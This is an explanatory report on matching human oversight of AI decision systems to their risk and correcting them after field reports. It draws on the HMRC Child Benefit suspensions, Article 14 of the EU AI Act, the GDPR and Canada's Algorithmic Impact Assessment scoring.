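# Matching human oversight to the risk of an AI system, and correcting the system after reports from the field

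## What do proportionate oversight and correction after deployment mean?

Human oversight of an artificial intelligence (AI) system consists of the arrangements that let people understand, monitor, override and stop the system while it is in use. Oversight is proportionate when its strength matches the system's risks, how independently it acts and the setting in which people use it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets this standard for high-risk systems. Correction after deployment is any change that stops or reduces a fault found in real use, such as a new instruction, a retrained model or the withdrawal of the system. Oversight needs correction because an overseer who catches a wrong output fixes only that output. The underlying fault remains, and the wrong outputs that overseers miss continue to do harm until someone corrects the system.

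Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing an AI model that selects claims for review in Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for people of working age, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). The provider is the organisation that develops the model, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the model in its own work, here the DWP. A department that builds its own model is both provider and deployer. The overseer is the person whose job is to watch the model's output and step in, perhaps a caseworker or a team leader. The affected person is the claimant, who doesn't use the system and may not know it exists.

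The DWP says that its staff will make all decisions, but staff can decide what every claimant should receive while a model chooses whose claims they examine. The department also distinguishes a review from a fraud investigation. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a written answer of 22 October, a minister stated that it does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reported that 20% of the claims that DWP staff checked under their review programme in 2024–25 were incorrect, so about four in five were correct. Whether a flag on a correct claim counts as an error depends largely on what follows, since a request for one more document is a nuisance but a stopped payment can leave the claimant unable to pay rent.

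The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes in unusual detail how HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, stopped Child Benefit payments while it checked whether claimants had moved abroad. To find those who had, the Home Office matched HMRC's list of claimants against airline passenger data. The auditors do not describe this data matching as AI, but the people involved had the same roles as they would with an AI system. In the first full rollout, from August 2025, HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payment as soon as it opened each one. By April 2026 it had confirmed 59% of these claimants, about 14,000, as eligible. Some of them may not have been, since HMRC had by then begun to accept confirmation by telephone without documents.

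### Risk, and where the human stands

Risk is the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. HMRC's later repairs addressed both parts. When it restarted the exercise in March 2026, it first checked payroll records for signs that a claimant was working in Britain, which makes a wrong flag less likely. It also gave claimants a month to prove their eligibility before it suspended anything. This reduces the severity of a wrong flag but not the number of wrong flags, because an eligible family now has to do some paperwork instead of losing its income. Severity can also outweigh a low probability. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), uses the example of a smart insulin pump, where even a rare error matters a great deal because the patient may inject the wrong dose.

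With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person has acted on it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by default while a person watches and can step in. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. If the person does nothing and the decision never takes effect, the person was in the loop; if it takes effect anyway, the person was at most on it. An approval button is therefore a gate and a short veto window is a switch, though the two screens may look much alike.

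A person's role in overseeing a system also depends on the decision involved. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that waits for the driver's consent before changing lanes but reroutes around traffic by itself, though the driver can overrule the new route. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route. Similarly, a benefits caseworker may be in the loop for every payment but have no part in choosing which claims to review.

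The power to decide whether, when and how to use the system ranks above both of these arrangements. AESIA calls it "human in command" and says it must always be present, whichever of the other arrangements a deployer chooses. Managers, or sometimes ministers in government, hold this power, and they do not exercise it case by case. HMRC's managers used it when they stopped opening new enquiries at the end of October 2025.

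AESIA usually recommends keeping a human in the loop for high-risk uses, even where the volume of actions is large. It is wary of letting a system act first because harm to people's rights can be hard to reverse. In its example of a system that proposes amounts of aid for poor families, a public official validates each proposal, partly because the task doesn't require an instant answer. Baum and Laux have less confidence in this arrangement. They argue that someone who has to click "approve" on every case, and does so without real judgement, isn't overseeing the process, and that a well-prepared person on the loop may protect people better. They reserve the term "human oversight" for that kind of corrective role, while AESIA uses it for either arrangement. One of their worries is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

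The HMRC case lends their doubts some support, though it does not show that anyone clicked without thinking. HMRC told the auditors that staff, not software, took every decision to suspend a payment. But these staff had less information than those in the pilot, where experienced staff had searched payroll records before opening an enquiry and so removed 12% of the matches. Those experienced staff were not available in time for the rollout, and HMRC judged the search too complicated for the temporary workers who replaced them, so it moved the check to the end of the process. Staff therefore decided on suspensions without the record that would have shown a claimant at work in Britain. The travel data alone were a poor guide, because someone who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home across the land border looked like an emigrant. When staff ran a simplified payroll check afterwards, HMRC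 automatically reinstated 5,327 payments, close to 40% of the claimants it eventually found eligible. The later check was more lenient than the original, so that share probably somewhat overstates what the original would have caught. Requiring a human decision gives staff a chance to use their judgement, but how well they can judge depends on records, training and time, which are easy to cut even while the requirement stays in place.

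### Correcting an output and correcting the system

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, consider oversight effective if it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm from the system. They distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person halts or changes a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, in which people look at many outputs together and then retrain, redesign or recalibrate the system or change the workflow around it. A radiologist who amends an AI-written report for one patient is exercising real-time oversight, while a designer who notices the model's performance slipping over many patients and retrains it is exercising systemic oversight. It is clearer to call the radiologist's act an override and the designer's a correction, because the two usually involve different people, often in different organisations, and take very different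 amounts of time.

However, they differ in whether a decision can still be changed, not in how much time has passed. Baum and Laux point out that an official who reviews a day's decisions in the evening, before any of them goes out, can still change each one. If the letters went out at noon, the same review can only influence the next day's decisions. A correction also doesn't have to involve changing software. HMRC mostly changed its procedures: it restored the payroll check, set up a dedicated team for claimants' calls, gave people four more weeks to reply and stopped opening enquiries.

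Someone has to learn of a fault before it can be corrected. Field feedback is information about a system in real use, such as complaints, user ratings, overrides and incident reports. Overrides are particularly useful because a trained person has already judged the output to be wrong, but the provider learns nothing from them if nobody records them. AESIA advises that the system log both the action it proposed and the action the responsible person finally took. Without such a log, diligent overseers can delay a correction, because they fix errors case by case and nobody further up sees a pattern. Gaube and colleagues therefore want the person who handles individual outputs to be able to alert those who can change the system.

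Time to correction runs from when a fault begins in use to when it stops causing harm. Organisations often count from a later point, and the difference can be large. HMRC changed its process within two to four weeks of problems emerging, which is quick for a large public body. But the first suspensions without the payroll check were in August, and HMRC did not halt new enquiries until the end of October, so the fault had been running for nearly three months. Most of that time passed before HMRC noticed the problem. Judging by the weekly figures the National Audit Office published, it might have noticed somewhat sooner. In the week beginning 29 September it handled 1,131 calls from claimants, up from 403 the week before, and calls rose from 8% to 13% of active enquiries. HMRC had expected more calls as it opened more enquiries, and saw the need to act only around the middle of October. The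 proportion had already reached 10% in August, but on just 85 calls, which would have given officials little reason for alarm at the time.

Stopping a fault does not repair the harm it has already done. HMRC had completed 76% of the enquiries into eligible claimants by mid-November and 93% by the end of December, so about 7%, or close to a thousand people, were still waiting for an answer two months after the last new suspension.

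### How missed errors build up

A simple calculation connects the work of overseers with the speed of correction. It requires one more term, the catch rate, which is the share of the system's wrong outputs that overseers notice and correct.

*uncaught errors = decisions per day × error rate × share missed by overseers × days until correction*

Suppose a hypothetical agency uses a system that makes 2,000 decisions a day and gets 2% of them wrong, which is 40 errors a day. Overseers catch half and miss 20. If the provider takes 10 days to correct the fault, 200 errors go uncaught. Either cutting the delay to 5 days or raising the catch rate from 50% to 75% would reduce the total to 100, and doing both would reduce it to 50.

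Because the terms multiply, faster correction prevents the most errors when overseers miss many of them, and better oversight prevents the most when correction is slow. At a catch rate of 50%, each day saved spares 20 people an uncaught error; at 90%, it spares 4. Raising the catch rate by one percentage point prevents 4 uncaught errors if the fault lasts 10 days and 40 if it lasts 100. Real catch rates are hard to establish and vary widely between tasks, so an agency that assumes a high one can easily conclude that speed does not matter.

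The formula also gives every day equal weight, but new systems rarely run at a steady volume. HMRC opened about 2,000 enquiries in the first seven weeks of its rollout. In the two weeks beginning 13 and 20 October, just as the problems were becoming clear, it opened 9,839, around two-fifths of the total, so a week's delay then did far more damage than one in August.

More seriously, the formula leaves out severity and reversibility. It counts a needless letter and a wrong dose of insulin as one error each, and it does not distinguish errors that can be reversed from those that cannot. HMRC could backdate the payments it had wrongly suspended, and by April 2026 it had paid 51 claimants a total of £3,200 in compensation. But a backdated payment does not undo weeks without the money, and no one can take back an injected dose. When harm is irreversible, correcting the system quickly protects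 only the next person, so nearly all the protection has to come before the output takes effect.

Gaube and colleagues warn that human oversight can also introduce inaccuracies and biases. In the illustration, the system gets 1,960 decisions right and 40 wrong each day. If overseers catch half of the errors but wrongly overturn just 1% of the correct decisions, they remove 20 errors and create about 20 new ones. The catch rate would still be 50%, but the agency would be paying for oversight that left about as many wrong decisions as before.

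Errors that nobody reports can go uncorrected indefinitely, because no one is looking for the fault. A lack of complaints is weak evidence that a system works. The total number of complaints about Child Benefit did not rise while HMRC's telephone lines filled up, so an official who watched only that figure would have seen nothing wrong. Some errors give the affected person no reason to complain, such as when a system misses a claim that pays too much. Others can be recorded as successes. HMRC ended the payments of people who did not answer its letter, so an eligible parent who never replied could be counted as a detected case of fraud or error.

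## What does the EU AI Act require when it says oversight must match risk?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers only high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do, or a safety component of one. It can also qualify because its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring or decisions about public benefits. In both cases, the provider must do most of the work Article 14 requires, and do it before the system reaches its users. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition that marks amendments, shows none in this article.

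### From residual risk to the stop button

Under paragraph 1, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, "in particular where such risks persist" after the provider has met the Act's other requirements on data quality, documentation, logging, transparency, accuracy and cybersecurity. Human oversight therefore deals mainly with this residual risk. A provider that trained its model on poor data cannot make up for it by telling customers to have someone check the results. The aim also covers foreseeable misuse, so the provider of a fraud-detection model must plan for caseworkers who treat a flag as proof.

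The remaining risk depends on the risk management process in Article 9. The provider identifies the known and foreseeable risks, removes what it can through design, adds controls for what it cannot remove, informs and trains deployers where necessary, and then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. AESIA's guide to Article 14 explicitly links oversight to this process by referring readers of paragraph 2 to its guide on risk management. Mistakes in risk management lead to mistakes in oversight. In the HMRC case, a risk assessment that overlooked journeys home across the Irish land border would have underestimated the residual risk and made light oversight look sufficient.

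Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of ..." of the system. A system can rate high on one of these factors and low on another. An insulin pump that proposes a dose and waits for a doctor's approval has little autonomy, but a wrong dose could kill. A system that ranks thousands of job applications overnight has a lot of autonomy, but the employer can redo the ranking in the morning if someone notices a problem. Article 14 contains no rule for weighing one factor against another.

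Under the same paragraph, the provider may build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For the insulin pump, the provider could build in a screen that withholds the dose until a doctor validates it. The hospital would still have to decide which doctors validate doses and who answers the pump's alerts.

In both cases the provider has to identify the measures before the system goes on the market, and so before seeing most of the places where people will use it. The provider works from the system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that this includes the context and conditions of use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A hospital with one doctor on duty for eighty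 pumps might formally fit that description. AESIA lets the deployer choose between a human in the loop and a human on the loop, and expects the provider to build the mechanisms for whichever the deployer needs. This is sensible because the deployer knows its own staff, but it fits poorly with paragraph 3, which requires the provider to identify the measures.

Paragraph 4 requires the provider to supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". AESIA recommends measures for each.

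| What the overseer must be able to do | What AESIA recommends |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Clear information on both, under the Act's transparency rules |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Training, and test sessions with deliberate errors |
| Interpret the output correctly | Explanations in language that suits the reader, including what would have changed the result |
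| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A suitable choice between a human in the loop and a human on the loop |
| Intervene in the system or stop it, so that it halts in a safe state | The same choice, plus a way to deactivate the system immediately |

AESIA considers that the powers to override and stop a system determine the level of human oversight. The system must stop safely, presumably because an insulin pump that simply switches off would leave a diabetic patient without insulin. AESIA also recommends a continuity plan so that a hospital or benefits office can carry on without the system.

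The requirement on automation bias is modest, since the provider only has to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias, not to resist it. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Because this is a share of errors, it does not show whether the clinicians did better or worse than they would have done alone. But even with their training, they made many of their mistakes by following the system.

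In AESIA's test sessions, the provider adds a mode in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs, such as an amount of aid that does not fit a family's income, and the deployer sees whether its staff notice and correct them. AESIA restricts this mode to test environments because a deliberate error in live use could lead to a real mistake. The results would give a deployer some idea of how often its staff catch errors before the system goes live, although people may check more carefully than usual when they know they are being tested.

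The qualifier "as appropriate and proportionate" lets these abilities vary between systems. It leaves open whether a provider may drop an ability or only scale it down.

All five are of little use if the deployer gives the job to the wrong person. Article 26, which also contains the deployer's duties to suspend a system and report serious incidents, requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. HMRC had temporary workers decide on suspensions without the payroll check, which shows how an organisation could fall short of such a rule even when a person decides every case. Bauer doubts that a regulator could reliably detect such a failure. An inspector can confirm that the deployer appointed and trained someone, but would find it much harder to establish whether that person could and would overturn a wrong output.

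### A requirement without a scale

Article 14 does not divide high-risk systems into levels or prescribe oversight for each level. It sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch and no limit on how many cases one person may supervise. Its only fixed number is in paragraph 5, which requires two people to separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, with some exceptions.

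AESIA's guide, dated December 2025, shows how hard this gap is to fill. It recommends measures for each paragraph of the article, but for paragraph 3, the rule on matching, it recommends every measure in the guide: sound design and development, an interface for the overseer, a governance model, deliberate errors in testing, and a decision on where the human stands. The provider of an insulin pump would get the same list as the provider of a far less dangerous high-risk system. AESIA does offer the general principle that the less a person is able to oversee a system, the more demanding its checks and governance should be, but it doesn't say how much more demanding. However, the guide is not binding, and AESIA wrote it as a stopgap until European standards are ready.

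Those standards are late. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are drafting them at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows a finished standard will generally be presumed to comply with the law. The original plan was to cover human oversight in the same standard as logging and transparency, prEN 18229-1, where "prEN" marks a draft. The German engineering association VDE still expected this in February 2026, when its *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) described the coming standard as a way to turn legal duties into engineering measures. But the draft that came out in May, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging in Part 1, and oversight has moved to Part 3, prEN 18229-3. The German standards institute, DIN, published that draft in August as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took comments until 7 October.

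The contents of Part 3 suggest a method for choosing oversight measures. Some clauses cover identifying risk scenarios, the timeframe for a reaction, and selecting and documenting measures. Others cover overloaded overseers and cases where a person cannot technically intervene in real time. The measures fall into three categories: retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. None of the category names refers to approving each output in advance, which AESIA prefers for high-risk uses.

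A reaction timeframe could give assessors something definite to check. If harm follows a wrong output within two seconds and a person needs ten to respond, training cannot make that person's oversight commensurate with the risk. The draft also limits residual risk where the provider relies on the deployer's measures, which could stop providers from using the instruction manual to shift most of the risk to deployers. However, DIN says the standard is not specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to settle how much oversight a benefits office needs compared with a hospital. The companion standard on risk management went out for comment in May 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives 30 March 2027 as that standard's publication date.

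### Is the Act really based on risk?

A provider has to know whether its system is high-risk before it can ask how much oversight is enough. The European Commission published draft guidelines on classifying systems as high-risk on 19 May 2026. *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, reported that consultation would run until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The guidelines will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission intends to issue separate guidance on the requirements for high-risk systems.

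Under the European Commission's draft, human involvement has "no effect on the classification" of a system on the Annex III list. The class depends on the system's intended purpose, and a system that scores applicants for a benefit has the same purpose whether or not an official reviews the scores. Bauer writes that, under the draft, a system stays high-risk if the person involved cannot overturn its output. This is correct but too weak, because the system stays high-risk even if the person can overturn it.

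Article 6(3) exempts systems with a minor role and lists four kinds of task that qualify: a narrow procedural task, an improvement to work that a person has already completed, the detection of patterns or deviations in past decisions, and preparation for an assessment. Human involvement can help a provider show that a task is one of these, but it does not exempt a system by itself. In the draft's example, a system that gives a benefits official references to the relevant law and internal guidance may count as preparation. It would not count if it recommended an outcome for the case. Systems that profile people cannot use the exemption.

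For systems that look for deviations in past decisions, the draft adds a condition that is more informative about good review than anything in Article 14. A human must review the case before the original assessment is changed. The review must be meaningful and comprehensive, so the reviewer must consider the evidence behind that assessment together with the system's finding.

Providers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify for the exemption. The Commission had proposed dropping the duty to register exempt systems in an EU database, but according to the law firm Cooley, Parliament and the member states kept the duty and only simplified the registration.

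All of this has raised doubts about whether the Act is truly risk-based. Apart from the four conditions, the draft allows no separate assessment of whether a listed system is dangerous. *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (Data Protection Report, 2026) interprets this to mean that a system is not generally exempt merely because it poses no significant risk. A tool that ranks applicants for a firm with two vacancies a year would be in the same class as one that screens a million people, however well it performed.

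The requirements for high-risk systems can be criticised on similar grounds. Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, broke Articles 9 to 15 into 87 separate requirements and had four raters sort them. Only 27, or 31%, directly addressed a source of risk specific to AI, such as biased data or automation bias. Another 40 prescribed a process and 20 prescribed documents. All 18 requirements in Article 9, which covers risk management, were about process, so the provider has to work out what the risks are.

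The Commission holds that the list already reflects a judgement about risk. It covers only certain uses within eight areas, and the Commission must review it every year and can amend it. A provider can also consult a list before there is any record of harm, and a company cannot avoid the requirements by giving an optimistic estimate of its own risks. Schnitzer and colleagues see the requirements' reliance on process as normal for EU product-safety law, in which legislators set general duties and standards bodies supply the technical detail. Their count is also rough. It gives a duty to print contact details the same weight as a duty to look for bias. The raters all came from AI engineering and research and had the same employer, and they agreed least about which requirements concerned AI risks. Article 14 itself does well in the count, with 8 of its 12 requirements classed as concerning AI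 risks.

The critics are right that systems enter the high-risk class by category, not by measured risk. Within the class, Articles 9 and 14(3) require the provider to make a judgement about the particular system. But the provider has no scale for that judgement, so the case for calling the Act risk-based depends heavily on unfinished standards.

### Two meanings of proportionality

Article 14(3) is about proportionality in the sense of matching safeguards to risk, so it concerns how closely people should watch a system. Courts use the same word for a different test, which they apply when a public body interferes with someone's rights. The measure must be suitable for a legitimate aim and necessary, meaning that no milder measure would achieve the aim equally well, and its benefits must justify the burden on the people it affects. Courts can use this test to decide whether an authority may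 use an AI system in a particular way at all.

HMRC's suspensions show why the difference matters. Stopping Child Benefit as soon as an enquiry opened was a suitable way to end payments to families who had left the country. Its necessity is doubtful, because HMRC later gave families a month to reply before suspending payments. A court would weigh the cost of paying emigrated families for that extra month against the hardship to eligible families. Having more staff check each suspension would have strengthened oversight, but it would not have justified stopping a family's payments before asking for proof.

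Under the Commission's draft, classifying a system as high-risk does not make its use lawful, and the deployer must still comply with fundamental rights and other legislation. The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" in Article 14(4) is less clear. If it means that oversight must match the risk, it can raise the demands on a dangerous system as well as lower them on a safer one. If it means that oversight must go no further than necessary, a provider could argue that an expensive safeguard does more than the aim requires.

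### The right to a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. According to Baum and Laux, the test under Article 22's wording is whether a person took part in the decision, while the test under Article 14 of the AI Act is whether a person could oversee the system effectively. Having an official approve every output without reading it might satisfy the GDPR's wording but would not satisfy the AI Act's.

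The Court of Justice has made the GDPR rule harder to satisfy with a token human. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates credit scores that banks use to decide on loans. In 2023 the court held that producing such a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. Having a bank employee make the final decision therefore does not necessarily take the process outside Article 22. It is still debatable how heavily the lender must rely on the score, but the judgment narrows the gap that Baum and Laux describe. They mention the judgment and add that their analysis does not settle when a score legally counts as a decision.

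This contrast is part of their case for a well-prepared person on the loop, who they expect will monitor and intervene consciously and so substantially reduce the system's risks. They also cite experiments by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which people formally made the decisions, but algorithmic risk scores sometimes made those decisions worse. The experiments are good evidence against relying on a nominal human in the loop, but they don't show that someone on the loop would do better.

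As a rough test, suppose that staff at the hypothetical agency from the previous section approve all 2,000 decisions a day, 40 of them wrong, and are so rushed that they catch only 10% of the errors, or 4 a day. The agency then moves them onto the loop, where they examine 200 cases a day, spend ten times as long on each, and catch 80% of the errors they see. If they pick the 200 at random, they will see about 4 errors and catch about 3, slightly fewer than before. If alerts steer them to cases that contain half of the day's errors, they will catch 16. The new arrangement catches more errors than the old one once the 200 cases contain more than 5, so its success depends mostly on whether the alerts find the right cases, and a system that is wrong without any sign of doubt may not trigger an alert.

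The agency would also have to hold back the decisions until the review ended. Baum and Laux cite psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 point that automation often leaves people with a harder task and less practice at it. They add that an overseer can lose independence over time. A doctor who has worked for years with an early-warning system in intensive care may come to see danger the way the system does, and will draw on that view even when overriding the system. When the same person runs and oversees the process, Baum and Laux recommend a separate reviewer at another level who looks at patterns across many decisions.

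Claimants could also object that, with a human on the loop, 1,800 of the 2,000 people would get a decision no human had examined, even if the agency caught more errors overall. The AI Act does not let the agency freely trade individual attention for fewer errors, because data protection law, including Article 22, still applies. The argument for a human on the loop is therefore most convincing as a case for adding real monitoring. It is a weak reason to remove people from decisions that are severe or hard to reverse, where AESIA's preference for a human in the loop makes more sense.

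### When the duties start

Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, which are listed in Annex III, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It postponed those for systems embedded in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Cooley says the Annex III date moved mainly because the standards were late, and companies would otherwise have had to prove compliance without a finished benchmark. For AI in machinery, the Omnibus largely replaces the Act's high-risk rules with those of the separate machinery law.

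According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), stand-alone systems already on the market before December 2027 will come under the rules only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits agency that installed a system in autumn 2027 and did not modify it would have almost three years before Article 14 applied to it. A private company with an older system may have no deadline at all, which gives it a reason to make small repairs even when a fault calls for a redesign.

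Bauer argues that until late 2027 contracts, if anything, will determine whether the person overseeing an AI system can really intervene. That may be true between businesses, but a claimant or loan applicant usually has no contract with the provider. For them, the rule already in force is Article 22 of the GDPR, with any protection the SCHUFA judgment adds.

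## How do governments turn a risk score into a required level of human involvement?

Canada has a scale for matching human involvement to risk, which Article 14(3) of the EU AI Act lacks. A federal department that wants software to make or support a decision about someone completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The total score places the system at one of four impact levels, and the level determines the minimum human involvement. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making sets these rules and has applied to new systems since April 2020. The Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers, issues such directives for the federal government, and its Secretariat maintains the questionnaire.

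Canada's directive applies even when an official makes the final decision. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system is covered if it produces a score, summary or recommendation that an officer reads before deciding. Software that follows fixed rules can count, as well as AI. The directive covers about 97 institutions, but not the Canada Revenue Agency, because of the statute that created it. That agency pays the country's child benefit, so a Canadian equivalent of HMRC's exercise would probably fall outside the directive.

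### From 106 answers to four levels

The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the measures a department takes to manage the risks. The answers to the risk questions add up to a raw impact score of at most 169 points. Up to 55 points come from the data the system uses and up to 52 from its impact on people, including how long the effects last and whether they are reversible. The project can add up to 22 points, the system 17, the algorithm 15 and the type of decision 8.

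The mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points, of which 10 are for consulting people and 67 are for measures such as data checks, audit trails, appeals and privacy protection. If a department earns at least 80% of these points, the tool deducts 15% from its raw score to get the final score. Otherwise, the final score equals the raw score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the level.

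| Level | Score | Approximate points out of 169 | Minimum human involvement in decisions | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (little to no impact) | 0–25% | 0–42 | None | Nobody specified |
| II (moderate) | 26–50% | 43–84 | None | Nobody specified |
| III (high) | 51–75% | 85–126 | Specific points for intervention, and a human final decision | Deputy head, the department's most senior official |
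| IV (very high) | 76–100% | 127–169 | The same as Level III | Treasury Board |

The last two columns follow the 2023 text of Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, and according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the changes strengthened testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials. A draft of the amendments, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the line between Levels II and III. It also proposed that people should be able to override the system's decisions even at the two lower levels, and that an assistant deputy minister should approve systems at those levels. The final wording may differ, since the subsection numbers on the current tool page do not match the draft's, but the page confirms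 that the extent of human involvement still rises with the level. *SCITUS* (2026), a paper on adapting American AI risk guidance to Canada, gives 24 June 2026 as the date by which existing systems had to comply.

The four levels have only two settings for human involvement in a decision. Levels III and IV require a human in the loop. At Levels I and II, the 2023 text did not require even a human on the loop, while the draft asked for something close to one. For human involvement, then, almost all that matters about a system's score is whether it is above or below 50%. Some safeguards are required for every system, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists testing for accuracy and bias before launch among them.

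### One point of mitigation

Suppose a system has a raw score of 95. That is 56% of 169, which puts it at Level III, where a person must make the final decision. Its department has 61 mitigation points, just short of the 61.6 (80% of the maximum) needed for a deduction. If the department adds one more safeguard and reaches 62, the tool deducts 15% of the raw score, or 14.25 points, leaving a final score of 80.75. That is 48% of 169, so the system moves to Level II and no longer needs a person to make the final decision.

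This calculation takes the deduction as 15% of the raw score, which is how the tool page words it. A published assessment by Public Services and Procurement Canada (PSPC), which administers federal pay, supports this reading. PSPC assessed an AI assistant for staff working through a backlog of pay cases. Its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* records a raw score of 54 and a final score of 46, and 54 less 15% is 45.9. Deducting 15% of the maximum score would have taken off far more. In the earlier example, it would have lowered the system's score to 41%, which is also Level II.

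In this way, raw scores from 85 to 99 drop from Level III to Level II, and raw scores from 127 to 149 drop from Level IV to Level III. At Level III, a person still has to make the final decision, but the department's deputy head can approve the system instead of the Treasury Board.

The deduction is reasonable in principle, since better safeguards leave less risk for human oversight to deal with, but Canada applies the same deduction whichever safeguards a department has. Strong privacy protection counts towards it, for example, but doesn't help someone the system wrongly refuses a benefit. A department could also get the deduction without consulting anyone, because it needs only 62 points and the other measures are worth 67.

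Any rule with a threshold creates a jump in requirements between similar systems, such as those scoring 49% and 51%. The deduction adds a second, avoidable jump. If the deduction grew gradually with each mitigation point, one extra safeguard would rarely decide whether a human has to be involved.

Real assessments come close to these thresholds. The 2024 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had maximums of 126 risk points and 46 mitigation points, which put the threshold for the deduction at 36.8 mitigation points. An earlier version of PSPC's assessment of the pay assistant had 37 and just qualified, while a 2023 assessment from the immigration department, IRCC, had 35 and did not. If both departments used the same scale, the pay assistant had a slightly higher risk score than the immigration system before the deduction (54 points against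 52) and a lower one after it (46 against 52). Both systems were at Level II with or without the deduction.

### What the points leave out

Because the tool adds points together, low scores in some areas can offset a very high score in another. A system that scored the maximum for its impact on people and for the type of decision, and zero everywhere else, would have 60 points, or 36%, and be at Level II. It would need another 25 points before the directive required a person to make the final decision. This is an extreme case, because a system with such serious effects would normally score points elsewhere too, for vulnerable clients or sensitive data. At the opposite extreme, a system that scored zero for impact and type of decision, and the maximum everywhere else, would have 109 points and be at Level III.

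Nobody has clearly justified these weights. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) criticises a model whose raw impact and mitigation scores match those of the Canadian tool. It finds no explanation of why some variables have a wider range of scores than others. It also objects to variables that combine several rights, such as a single rating for equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy. A department that expects a severe loss of privacy and no effect on equality has to give one rating for both.

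Another weakness is the Secretariat's instruction to "select the lowest score option" when a department does not know the answer to a question. This is cautious for the mitigation questions, since a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but for the risk questions, not knowing the answer makes the system look safer. If the department with a raw score of 95 could not answer questions worth 11 of those points, it would record 84, or just under 50%, and reach Level II without any deduction. Choosing the highest score for an unknown risk would give departments a reason to find out how serious it is. It might also push a new project into Level III simply because it was at an early stage, although the department must repeat the assessment before launch, when it should know more.

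### Who checks the department's answers

The department that wants the system also scores it. PSPC's pay assistant advises staff on cases more than a year old, many caused by problems with the federal Phoenix payroll system. PSPC rated the assistant's effect on people's economic interests as "little to no impact", which added one point. In its explanation, PSPC mentioned cost savings and better service but not what a wrong recommendation could do to someone's pay. For health and well-being, PSPC chose "moderate impact", which added two points, but the effect it described was a benefit, less tedious work for the pay staff.

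The level may still be right. Staff review every recommendation and, as PSPC points out, can amend a wrong transaction. Even the most severe rating for economic interests would probably have added only about three points, and the system was at least ten points short of Level III. One generous answer is unlikely to change the level unless the score is already near a threshold, but a habit of generous answers across the 65 questions could.

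Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) made a more debatable judgement about a system that sorts visitor visa applications. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the department's assessment with what applicants wrote on Reddit. The system approves eligibility in some cases, but officers make every refusal and screen the applications it has approved. IRCC put the system at Level II and rated its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the system only sorts applications and only automates favourable findings.

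Applicants wrote about waiting a long time for decisions that their weddings, parents' visits and new jobs depended on. These posts are not a representative sample, and they do not show that the sorting system caused any of the delays. But they suggest a possible harm that is missing from IRCC's reasoning. An application that the system marks as complex might wait longer than others, even though no software can refuse it.

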